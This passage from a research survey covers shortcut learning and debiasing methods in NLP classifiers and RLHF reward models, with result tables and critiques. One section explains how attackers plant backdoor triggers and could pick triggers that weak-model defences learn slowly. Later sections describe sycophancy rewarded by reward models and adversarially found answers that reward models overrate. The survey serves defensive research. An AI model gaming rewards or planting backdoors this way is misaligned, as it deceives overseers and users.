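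The size of the increase may be quite different. If the targeted cue always predicts the correct label in training, a good bias-only model gives that label a probability near 1 on every example that contains the cue. Reweighting and product of experts then give those examples almost no influence, whereas adversarial training leaves them at full weight. The adversarially trained model therefore has more opportunity to learn the task itself and may rely less on the hidden cue.

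An adversary could also cause less displacement because it fails to remove the targeted cue. In the experiments on hypothesis-only cues and demographic attributes, adversarial training often left much of the original bias in place. A model that still uses the targeted cue is less likely to rely on the hidden one, as the results for confidence regularisation suggest. Low reliance on the hidden cue would therefore be a good result for an adversary only if reliance on the targeted cue had also fallen.

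This would be easy to test on the six planted datasets. An adversary could try to predict from the model's representation which targeted word, if any, an example contains. Researchers could then compare both reliance scores with those of a reweighted model that is equally accurate on examples with neither cue.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger pretrained model, and reported largely similar behaviour. But in the plot that supports this, the caption refers to the hidden cue and the axis label refers to the targeted one. They did not test models that learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

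### Hypothesis cues and word overlap in natural data

MultiNLI has two well-known, naturally occurring shortcuts, hypothesis-only cues and word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against each separately and then against both. They tested for reliance on hypothesis-only cues with MNLI-hard, the MultiNLI counterpart of SNLI-hard, and for reliance on word overlap with HANS. Reweighting here means their version, with the squared factor.

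| Trained against | Method | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ordinary training | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Hypothesis cues | Reweighting | 78.92 | 60.63 |
| Overlap | Product of experts | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Overlap | Reweighting | 77.66 | 69.26 |
| Both | Product of experts | 78.61 | 68.04 |
| Both | Reweighting | 78.36 | 69.10 |

With product of experts, training against hypothesis cues raised accuracy on MNLI-hard by 1.7 points and lowered it on HANS by 1.5. The drop on HANS is consistent with displacement, but it could easily be chance, because the ordinary model's HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across four runs. Training against overlap did not lower accuracy on MNLI-hard, so there is no sign of displacement in the other direction.

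This evidence is much weaker than that from the planted experiments, but the test is also less sensitive. A gain of 1.7 points on MNLI-hard suggests that the model's reliance on hypothesis cues fell only slightly, so there was little for another shortcut to replace. Ordinary BERT also already gets most of the misleading HANS examples wrong, so its reliance on overlap has limited room to increase.

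The HANS result shows that protection against one shortcut did not extend to the other. Developers who trained BERT against hypothesis cues and tested it only on MNLI-hard would have seen an improvement, even though the model still relied on overlap at least about as much as before.

#### Training against both

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a separate bias-only model for each shortcut. Their joint product of experts multiplies the main model's predictions by those of both bias-only models. Their joint reweighting averages the two bias-only predictions before calculating the weight.

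Averaging weakens the correction when only one shortcut solves an example. Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and the overlap model gives each of the three labels one third. With the hypothesis-only model alone, the weight is $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$. With both, the average probability is 0.617 and the weight is $(1-0.617)^2=0.15$, about 15 times as large. The product of experts doesn't have this problem, because multiplying by equal probabilities has no effect.

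Joint reweighting and the joint product of experts performed similarly. Each kept about 60% of its single-shortcut version's gain on MNLI-hard. On HANS, joint reweighting did as well as training against overlap alone, and the joint product of experts did 1.7 points better. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline.

So developers can reduce reliance on two shortcuts together if they have a good bias-only model for each. But MultiNLI contains more than two. *UNMASK* tested ten surface features that predict MultiNLI labels by editing each one out of examples while preserving the relationship between the sentences. The edits changed an ordinary BERT model's predictions in the expected direction for nine of the features, and RoBERTa's for six. A model trained to avoid some of these features could rely instead on any that lack their own bias-only model.

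### Two shortcuts in images

Experiments with images provide stronger evidence of displacement and a solution that works when developers know both cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made pictures of cars to test whether models can tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures.

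Li and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for the shortcuts. One of them, group DRO, divides the training examples into groups and minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst. The table shows accuracy on pictures in which one or both cues mislead, calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
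| Ordinary | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With labels for the background only, accuracy fell by 17 points on pictures where the object misleads. With labels for the object only, it fell by 18 points where the background misleads. The other three methods showed the same pattern. In all eight combinations of method and label, the accuracy gap for the unlabelled shortcut widened by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

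Labels for both shortcuts narrowed both gaps for all four methods, but the narrower gaps overstate the improvement because they are measured relative to accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set. That accuracy fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%. In the table, group DRO with both labels does better than ordinary training on pictures where both cues mislead, but slightly worse when only the background does.

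Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble did better. It trains on pictures with backgrounds and objects swapped between the two types of car, and uses a separate final layer for each kind of swap. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but developers have to know both kinds of shortcut to make the swaps. Its accuracy on pictures like those in the training set was 96.7%, so a model can rely less on both cues without losing much accuracy.

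None of these methods uses gradient reversal, and image models may replace one cue with another more readily than language models do. Still, the results follow the same pattern as those of the planted text experiments, despite the different data and methods. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys models that learn tasks from examples in their prompts.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* lists how coexisting shortcuts affect each other as an open research question that is harder to answer when some of the shortcuts are unknown. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* reports that mitigation with some choices of subgroups gives worse results than no mitigation.

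### Spillover between social biases

Larger language models raise a related question, which is whether reducing one social bias increases another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this on ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They targeted bias about gender, profession, race or religion, and measured all four each time. They used four interventions:

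- Logit steering estimates a direction in the model's internal vectors from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", then removes that direction at the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching does the same at each of the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that stereotypes and their opposites become equally likely.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the targeted stereotype.

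The test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the related continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score, ICAT, measures both:

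$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Ten models, four interventions and four target biases make 160 experiments. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of them. Each experiment also produced three scores for biases it did not target, and 31.5% of these 480 scores became significantly worse.

The combined score can worsen without any increase in stereotyping. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its LMS falls to 80 and its SS stays at 60, the combined score falls to 64. The 31.5% therefore includes an unknown share of cases in which the model became less coherent but no more biased.

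Some of the averages suggest general damage of this kind. The combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 when race was. If the main problem were a shift from one bias to another, we would expect better scores for the targeted bias than for the untargeted one. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also found that BiasEdit significantly lowered the language modelling scores of every model tested.

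The stereotype score alone is more direct evidence. Chand and colleagues report many cases in which it fell for the targeted bias and rose for another. However, the interventions often failed to lower it even for the targeted bias. BiasEdit did so in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompt debiasing, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. Any decrease counts as a success in these figures, even one from 52 to 40, which leaves the model further from the ideal of 50.

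Religion had the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers, but only 78 test examples. With so few examples, a stereotype score near 50 has a standard error of almost 6 points. Comparing the same examples before and after an intervention reduces this uncertainty, but Chand and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may have exaggerated the changes.

The design can also show less about displacement than the planted experiments can. In those experiments, BERT learned a task from data in which a second cue predicted the label, so training rewarded it for using that cue once the first was gone. Logit steering, activation patching and prompt debiasing involve no training, and BiasEdit does not train the model to predict task labels. Chand and colleagues instead attribute the spillover to overlap between the model's representations of different social groups, so that changing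 one also changes the others. This overlap could make an untargeted bias weaker or stronger without any competition between shortcuts.

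## Methods for shortcuts nobody has named

To build a bias-only model, developers must choose which part of the input it sees, such as the hypothesis without the premise. Several methods avoid that choice by relying on an assumption about how shortcuts behave. They usually assume that a model learns shortcuts before it learns the task, or that a model too weak for the task can still learn them. Developers can then train a deliberately limited model on the whole input and treat the examples it solves confidently as probably biased. Its predictions replace the bias-only model's in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation.

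### Training a deliberately poor model

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), who also proposed confidence regularisation, first tested the assumption on a planted shortcut. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the version. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs where the number matched the label and close to 0% where it didn't.

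The shallow model is therefore a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 training pairs, with three passes over them. It then predicts the labels of the remaining pairs. The repetition matters because a model trained with a single pass over 5,000 pairs followed the number but gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4. Reweighting with such a model would give nearly every example a similar weight.

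The table compares this approach with methods that use a named bias (word overlap for MultiNLI and cues in the claim for FEVER). The last column gives results on a FEVER challenge set where the claim alone is no help.

| Training | Bias | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 84.5 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | Named | 83.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| Reweighting | Shallow model | 81.4 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
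| Product of experts | Named | 82.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | Shallow model | 80.7 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | Named | 84.5 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | Shallow model | 83.9 | 67.7 | 66.1 |

On the challenge sets, using the shallow model works nearly as well as using a named bias. With reweighting and product of experts, it lowers ordinary MultiNLI accuracy by about two more points, probably because the shallow model flags more of the training data. The named-bias figures come from earlier papers, so differences of a point may reflect other training details.

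The trade-off is worse on a dataset of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates. Reweighting with the shallow model raised F1 on misleading non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 when reweighting with a named bias. But F1 on ordinary duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7, compared with 85.5 for the named bias. So part of the larger gain probably comes from the trained model answering "not a duplicate" more often.

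A shallow model may also make the main model less likely to shift to a hidden shortcut, because a shallow model can pick up several cues at once. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples. One did no better than chance. The other nine scored 79% to 85% on pairs that word overlap can solve and 72% to 77% on pairs that the hypothesis alone can solve. On four other NLI datasets, confidence regularisation gained an average of 1.1 points with the shallow model and 0.4 with the named bias, although most of the 1.1 comes from a 3-point gain on SICK.

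#### A model that is too small

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the model's size instead of its data. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and trains on all of MultiNLI. It scores 67% there but 0.4% on the non-entailed half of HANS, so it almost always follows the overlap rule. TinyBERT learned both known shortcuts, though neither was specified in its training. When the researchers examined the 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong, they found that it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation in 43% of them, and entailment for a pair with high word overlap in another 43%.

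They then trained BERT in a product of experts with the weak learner, both with and without some of the ordinary loss added back. The last row is Clark and colleagues' product of experts, which uses word overlap as a named bias.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Weak learner | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
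| Weak learner plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |
| Named bias | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | – |

Averaged over both halves of HANS, training against the weak learner gives 68.8% accuracy and training against the named bias gives 67.9%, so developers would have done as well without knowing about word overlap. On MNLI-hard, where hypothesis cues don't help, BERT's accuracy hardly changed, even though the weak learner also relies on negation, which is one of those cues.

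Naming the bias worked better on FEVER than inferring it with a weak learner. The weak learner raised accuracy on the challenge set from 55.1% to 60.0%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts, which used a named bias, raised it from 56.5% to 66.3%. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, observe that across the field, methods that infer the bias usually do worse than methods that use a named one when the bias is well defined.

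The weak learner also has to be weak enough. Sanh and colleagues tried larger ones, up to 41 million parameters. When trained with the largest, BERT got 97% of the non-entailed HANS examples right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A weak learner of that size learns much of the task itself and solves most examples with confidence. BERT then learns mainly from the few examples the weak learner gets wrong, and ends up contradicting its predictions.

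### An adversary that looks for high loss

The adversaries in earlier experiments predicted a named attribute or the task label. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give the adversary a different job, which is to find the kinds of example on which the main model does badly. It receives an example's features and label and outputs a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight in the main model's loss is then

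$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. If the adversary outputs 0.9 for one example and 0.1 for three others, the weights are 4 and 1.33. The adversary trains to make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the main model trains to make it small. The 1 in the formula keeps every example in play.

The adversary works best when it is simple, and a linear one did best in these experiments. An adversary that could single out any example would put its weight on outliers. A linear adversary can raise the weight only of a region, such as all positive examples with a low value of some feature. The method therefore relies on the group it should help being recognisable from the features and the label.

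Lahoti and colleagues tested this on three tables of personal data, not on text. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On US census records, AUC for the smallest demographic group rose from 0.875 to 0.942, although the model never saw race or sex. On criminal records, AUC for the worst-off group fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers suggest this was because race was much harder to predict from the features there and because the labels are known to be noisy.

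They then flipped some of the census labels at random to study the effect of noise. Performance fell because the loss is high both when the model gets a correctly labeled example wrong and when the label itself is wrong, and the adversary can't distinguish the two. An older method, which puts weight on the worst-fitting examples wherever they are, had been set for a group size of 20%. It did about as well while fewer than 20% of labels were wrong, but much worse beyond that. Random errors are scattered, so a linear adversary can't isolate them in one region, which gives some protection. Annotators' mistakes in language data are less likely to be random. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of sentence, those sentences form a region, and the adversary would give them more weight.

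### Confident predictions and influential words

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) treats an ordinarily trained model's high confidence as the sign of a shortcut. When that model gives a label a probability above 0.9, the method moves part of the example's label to an extra dummy class, which the final model ignores when it makes predictions. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.1% but lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.2%. High confidence is an imprecise sign of a shortcut, however. On FEVER, the model was that confident on over 90% of ordinary test examples and on about 80% of challenge examples, where the shortcut doesn't help.

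Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, look for individual shortcut words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train BERT on the task in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, measure how much each token contributes to the probability of the correct label. They use Integrated Gradients, which moves the word vectors in small steps from zero to their real values and averages the gradients along the way. The three tokens with the largest contributions count as shortcut tokens.
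3. Train a small classifier on those tokens alone. The more unevenly it spreads its probabilities over the labels, the more likely the method is to mask the tokens.
4. Train the final model on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for giving different predictions with and without the mask.

The second step finds the words the model relies on most, but the model may be right to rely on them. Li and colleagues give the example of "excellent" in a film review, and partly for this reason they mask tokens only some of the time. Among the selected tokens, "not", "no" and "never" are the most associated with contradiction, which fits the known bias. "The" and "and" are the most associated with entailment.

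The classifier in the third step got 97% of MultiNLI examples right, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it measures shortcuts well. But BERT gets only about 84% right on new examples when it sees both sentences in full, so three ordinary words cannot plausibly carry that much information. A likelier explanation is that the choice of tokens leaks the correct label, because the method picks tokens by their contribution to that label and the first model had trained on the same examples.

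The final model still improved. It scored 68.6% on HANS, about level with the best earlier method in the comparison (68.7%). Its MNLI-hard score rose from 77.0% to 78.8%, with no loss on MultiNLI. On misleading Quora pairs it scored 41.8%, compared with 33.5% for ordinary training and 57.4% for reweighting with a shallow model. But reweighting lowered ordinary Quora accuracy by about six points, while DBR lowered it by only 0.3.

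### Hard examples and easy ones

All of these methods use difficulty, or something close to it, as a substitute for knowing the shortcut, but an example may be hard because its label is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 examples are mislabeled, and a shallow model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on 70 examples and 0.1 on the other 30, including those five. Reweighting then multiplies the loss by 0.1 on the 70 and by 0.9 on the 30. The mislabeled examples are 5% of the data but get 13% of the total weight.

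An example may be easy for a shallow model because the model has learned part of the task rather than a shortcut. On pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, Utama and colleagues' shallow models scored 56% to 59%, far above the 33% expected from guessing. They must have learned something besides word overlap, and some of it was probably part of the task.

In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) examined how often an ordinary BERT relies on more than a biased model's shortcut when both classify an example correctly. A debiasing method would give these examples less weight. They deleted one token at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed each model's score for the correct label. If the two models depend on different tokens, BERT isn't just repeating the biased model's shortcut. In one MultiNLI example, the biased model predicted contradiction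 mostly from "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

Two annotators judged 1,000 examples to set the threshold for counting two patterns as different, and they agreed on about 90% of the examples both had seen. By this standard, BERT and the biased model used different evidence on 32% of the easy MultiNLI examples, whether the biased model was a hypothesis-only model or TinyBERT. For TinyBERT on FEVER, the figure was close to 50%. The models differed most often on entailed pairs and least often on contradictions, where BERT mostly used the same cues as the biased model.

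Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving these examples less weight wastes training data unnecessarily. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they did not train a model with the examples restored to measure the gain. As they acknowledge, BERT could also be using a different shortcut on these examples. But their explanation fits the loss of ordinary accuracy in the tables above, and it fits the results of Utama and colleagues, who gradually weakened the shallow model's influence during training. With product of experts, this recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. When they removed the shallow model's influence entirely by the end of training on the Quora data, the main model went back to its original behaviour.

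### Two features and no way to choose

A more basic problem is that even perfect labels and unlimited data may not distinguish a shortcut from a task feature. Suppose two features each match the label in 80% of examples, but one belongs to the task and the other is a shortcut. The dataset would be the same if their roles were reversed, so a method can't use the examples and labels alone to determine which feature to drop.

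Unequal features don't solve this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a case in which one feature matches the label 75% of the time and another 85%. The data come in equal parts from two sources, but the sources are not marked. Two different histories could have produced them:

| History | Source | First feature matches | Second feature matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature is genuine | 1 | 75% | 80% |
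| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Second feature is genuine | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |

The genuine feature is the one whose relationship with the label stays the same across sources, so it is easy to spot when the sources are marked. Once the sources are mixed, both histories give 75% and 85%, and each combination of the two features and the label is as common in one history as in the other. The paper proves that such an alternative history exists for data of this kind in general.

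Lin and colleagues then built both histories from images of handwritten digits. In one dataset, shape is the genuine feature and colour is the shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the test images, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape genuine | Colour genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | 21.2 | 74.2 |
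| Environment inference (EIIL) | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, sources marked | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL uses an ordinary model's behaviour to guess which source each example comes from. This works when the ordinary model has learned the shortcut. When colour is the genuine feature, the ordinary model has mostly learned the right feature, because colour is easier to learn and more predictive than shape. EIIL then discards colour and relies on shape, which is the shortcut in this case. Only the method that is told which source each example comes from does well on both datasets.

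The theorem therefore doesn't rule out success with shallow and weak models, but that success depends on an assumption the training data cannot confirm. In NLI the assumption is reasonable for the known cues, since a cue like "nobody" is much easier to learn than entailment. But a weak learner could miss a shortcut that only a large model can detect, such as an annotator's habits of reasoning.

ZIN infers the sources from extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. This information must add nothing about the label once the genuine features are known, and every shortcut must vary with it. Splits computed from the inputs and labels alone can break the first condition. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to detect smiling and the shortcut was gender. In the worst test condition, ordinary training and ZIN with one extra annotation both got 47.6%.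 ZIN got 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, none of which was gender. Invariant risk minimisation, with gender labels, got 75.0%.

For NLI, the identity of the crowd worker might serve the same purpose. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption, so a worker's identity is a poor predictor of the label, but workers probably differ in the words they favour. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

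### Choosing the settings

Every method here has settings that someone must choose, such as the size of the weak learner. If developers choose them by the score on a challenge set, they have named the bias that the set tests for. In Sanh and colleagues' results, ordinary training does best on MultiNLI, training with the weak learner does best on HANS, and adding the ordinary loss to the weak learner method does best on MNLI-hard, so the choice of test set affects which method looks best. Picking the model with the best HANS score selects against reliance on word overlap, as building an overlap model does, but with less control. Lin and colleagues note that another method, which gives more weight to examples with a high initial loss, relies on a small validation set annotated for the shortcut to tune its parameters.

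Utama and colleagues avoided this. They chose the shallow model's sample size and number of passes so that it had 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples and a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. Both conditions can be checked with training data alone. They came from the experiment with planted numbers, so they are a guess about what real shortcuts look like, but nobody adjusted them to HANS. Lahoti and colleagues likewise tuned for overall AUC without group labels.

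All these researchers still needed challenge sets or group labels to find out whether their methods had worked. Lahoti and colleagues name this as a limitation, since developers without such labels cannot check whether the method worked in a real application. Published methods across the field have probably also been selected for good results on known challenge sets, because a method that did not improve results on HANS would have been hard to publish as a debiasing method.

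### Shortcuts planted by an attacker

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants on purpose. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some training texts and gives those texts a label of their choice. The trained model behaves normally unless a text contains the trigger. Developers know that such attacks exist but not what the trigger is, so a backdoor is also an unnamed shortcut.

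*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) adapts product of experts as a defence against backdoors. A deliberately weak trigger-only model learns the backdoor, and the main model trains in combination with it. The assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn is more plausible here than for natural data, because an attacker makes the trigger a strong predictor so that it works reliably.

Poisoned examples differ from naturally biased ones in that their labels may be wrong. "Nobody is doing tricks" contradicts its premise, so whatever the main model learns from that pair is true. Anything it learns from a poisoned pair is harmful. The main model learns little from the poisoned pair if the trigger-only model is confident. But suppose there are two labels, the main model is undecided, and the trigger-only model gives the attacker's label a probability of only 0.6. The combined loss is then 0.51, not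 far below the 0.69 of ordinary training, and the main model learns the attacker's label. The method therefore adds denoising to the product of experts.

The training data may also contain no examples in which the trigger appears with the right label, so the main model would have no exceptions to learn from, whereas with word overlap it does. Sanh and colleagues saw a related effect with a planted cue in MultiNLI. As the share of examples in which the cue gave the right label approached 100%, their method lost accuracy too. An attacker who expects a limited trigger-only model can also look for a trigger that such a model learns slowly, such as a sentence structure instead of a word.

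## Known shortcuts in generative models and reward models

Nearly all the models discussed so far chose from a short list of labels, so they could only use a cue that was already in the input. A model that writes its own answers can also produce the cue, and it will do so more often if training rewards the cue.

Developers commonly train such models on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model, called the policy at this stage, then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

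A shortcut can enter through the prompt, which may contain the user's opinion, through the preference data, where preferred answers may tend to be longer, or through the reward model, which may have learned to score bold text higher. Some of these cues are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

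Sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user, is harder to count and can enter the data even when the instructions forbid it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that the language model Gemma gave under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Constraining the weights of undesirable behaviours to zero or below made the reward model less sensitive to users' opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that for many prompts containing a misconception, public reward models on average score agreeing with it higher than correcting it.

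### A small case with length

Reward models usually model the probability that one answer is preferred to another as $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' respective scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the longer answer wins 80 of 100 pairs, and the reward model's only input is which answer is longer. Training will then give the longer answer a bonus $w$ with $\sigma(w)=0.8$, so $w\approx1.39$. The table shows how different changes to the data affect this bonus.

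| Training pairs | Longer answer wins | Best length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20 won by the longer answer, 20 by the shorter | 50% | 0 |
| Only pairs of equal length | – | Any value |
| Original 100, plus 100 ties between an answer and a padded copy | 65% | 0.62 |
| Original 100, plus 60 in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one | 50% | 0 |

Length-matched pairs remove the length cue from the data, but they don't train the reward model not to use it. Both answers get the same length bonus, which cancels out, so a preference for length left over from earlier training would survive. Counterfactual pairs, which change one property of an answer and keep the rest, do push the bonus towards zero, but if they are labelled as ties, the original pairs still pull it up. A real reward model also uses the content of the answers, which may explain some of the original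 preferences and leave less for length to explain.

A bonus of 0.62 may be almost as harmful as one of 1.39 once a policy trains on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If a short and a long answer are equally good and equally likely at first, and $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of 1.39 for the long answer makes it about a million times as likely as the short one, and a bonus of 0.62 makes it about 490 times as likely. The policy writes the long answer more than 99% of the time in both cases. Even a bonus of 0.1 would make it do so 73% of the time.

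### Biases that remain in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

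None of the five models did. The oldest performed at chance when answers were concise but mostly chose correctly when the right answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, which probably created the opposite bias. The models were also biased against hedging. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

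The researchers' remedy resembles linear concept erasure. For length, they average the reward model's final-layer vectors separately for padded and concise answers, use the difference between the averages as the length direction, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position, with no significant loss on a general benchmark. It did not work well against sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

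*HARVE* (2026) removes several directions at once from the layer that produces the score. It estimates them from a few matched pairs of good and deceptive answers, and reports that this gave better robustness on eight reward models than fine-tuning did. Both methods need examples of the bias they remove.

### Naming what makes an answer good

Earlier work started from a named shortcut. ODIN, a reward-model architecture from 2024, was designed to separate length from the rest of the preference signal. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method in which they specify the qualities that should matter but not the shortcuts.

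A language model lists qualities such as factuality, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. But a more complete answer is often longer, so these pairs could teach it to reward length again. Crome therefore also places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For each tie, the intended loss is

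$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)+\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)\big]$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. The published objective subtracts this term, which would push the scores apart. That is probably a notation error.

Ties that pair two answers with an unrelated question may not remove a reward model's preference for length. The model could learn to detect that neither answer addresses the question, score both the same, and still favour longer answers when the question is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question and rewrite the worse answer to match the better one in content. These gave the best results on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of benchmark items without changing their meaning. The ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on the unchanged benchmark, RewardBench.

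Crome was not trained on reWordBench's changes, so the benchmark tests it on cues absent from training. When trained on examples written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome did better than the comparison models on 21 of 23 types of change. When trained on examples from a smaller open model, it did better on 18. The table gives accuracy for the version trained on the smaller model's examples. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts.

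| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61 | 59.97 | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53 | 64.68 | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from higher accuracy on the unchanged items. When the items are changed, its accuracy drops only 0.6 points less than RRM's. Its drop is 3.4 points smaller than the ordinarily trained model's, which is better evidence of robustness, though all three models still lose more than 17 points.

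The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers and had GPT-4 compare the picks. Crome's lead over ordinary training grew from 14 percentage points with 4 candidates to 23 with 32, which they take as a sign of robustness to rare shortcuts. But Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every number of candidates, and its lead grew mainly because the share of ties fell from 58% to 33%. The growing lead therefore doesn't show that Crome's advantage increases when rare shortcuts are more likely to appear.

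### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, name neither shortcuts nor qualities. Their adversary is a language model that learns to write answers the reward model overrates. The method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Train the adversary to get a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second one.
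2. Keep answers that the target scores above its average for ordinary answers and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each with an ordinary answer labelled as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

An attack succeeds if the target reward model scores the adversary's answer higher but a judge prefers the other answer. The table shows success rates against three large reward models. Human judges evaluated 50 examples per method.

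| Reward model | What it overrated | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Missing punctuation | 79% | 82% |

Developers probably would not have listed all these cues in advance. The second row also shows a risk in using a language model as the judge, since the same answers may fool it.

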